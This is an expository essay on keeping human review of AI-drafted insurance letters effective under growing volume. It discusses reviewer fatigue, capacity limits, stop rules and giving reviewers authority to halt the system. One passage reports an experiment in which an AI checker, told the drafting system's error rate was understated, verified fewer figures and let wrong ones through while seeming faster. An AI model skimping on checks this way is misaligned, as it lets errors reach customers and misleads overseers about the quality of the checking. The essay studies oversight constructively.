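Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine these remedies. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits work even when a reviewer's judgment has already slipped, while an on-screen question helps only if the reviewer thinks about it. This is a good reason to put scheduling first. But their list, drawn from earlier research and some new proposals, does not show how much each remedy helps. A team that adopted all of them would also have little time to read letters.

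Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to AI agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The first point is stronger, because although rapid change makes adaptation harder, a reviewer who sees her own misses every week may still be able to learn.

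Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust the AI too much, and that no screen design removes the strain of a long session. In the insurance example, even a perfect log would not give the team the 60 hours it lacks.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that laws require oversight now, and that systems trained on human preferences inherit the mistakes of tired raters. Even if they are right, the objection has some merit for routine work. If serious errors fell from 40 a day to 4, reviewers doing random checks would need about 29 hours to catch each error, and the company might reasonably spend that time on other work.

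### When there are more letters than the team can check

Suppose the AI system starts to draft 3,000 letters a day, 2% of the letters still contain serious errors, and the team stays the same. If the 600 riskiest letters now contain 53% of the errors, reviewers catch about 28 errors a day, up from 23. A manager who counts only caught errors will see an improvement, even though the number that reach customers rises from 17 to 32 a day.

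Asking people to work faster is the wrong response. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had less time per application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Longer hours are also risky, as Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer illustrated.

Hiring helps, but only for a while if volume keeps growing. In Naito's model, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years when the workload grows by 30% a year. Naito writes about institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit work, and proposes a cap on what they admit for review. The insurance company can limit its volume more easily because it runs the system that writes the letters and can have it produce fewer.

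Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load in advance. When work exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This is advice rather than a trial result, but it means nobody has to argue for a slowdown in the middle of a busy week. The insurance team could use the following rules, whose thresholds are assumptions.

1. The company measures the load in reviewing minutes, so a ten-page report counts for more than a short letter.
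2. The limit on pace stays in force however long the queue is. Letters that the software has selected for review wait until someone has checked them.
3. If selected letters wait more than one working day, the AI system drafts fewer new ones, starting with those that customers need least urgently. Staff write urgent letters themselves if necessary.
4. If the monthly random sample implies that more than 20 serious errors a day reach customers, the company reduces the number of letters or adds trained reviewers until the estimate falls.
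5. If reviewers find four or more serious errors among the 80 random letters in one day, the system stops and the company holds all unsent letters.

The fifth rule should cause a false alarm only about once a year, because the team normally finds fewer than one error a day in that sample. If a faulty update put errors in 10% of the low-ranked letters, the rule would have about a 90% chance of stopping the system on the first day.

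Slowing the system also harms people, such as a customer waiting for a payment, so the company may prefer to stop checking some simple type of letter. It needs good evidence first. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, reviewers need to check about 3 divided by that limit letters and find no errors. For a limit of 1 in 500, that is about 1,500 letters. Reviewers who catch only 85% of errors would need to check about 1,765, and the count would have to restart with a new version of the model.

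Lijo also tested the effect of trusting a system too much, using an AI model as the checker. When the instructions understated the drafting system's error rate tenfold, the checker verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the stated rate was correct. As a result, 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none under the correct rate. The checker also worked faster when it verified fewer figures, so a company that measures only reviewing time would have counted the result as an improvement. People may react differently to an understated error rate.

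Someone must have the authority to apply these rules. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow or undo actions that have not yet taken effect. At the insurance company, the head of the review team should be able to stop the letters without asking the department that sends them, and that department should need her agreement to restart them.
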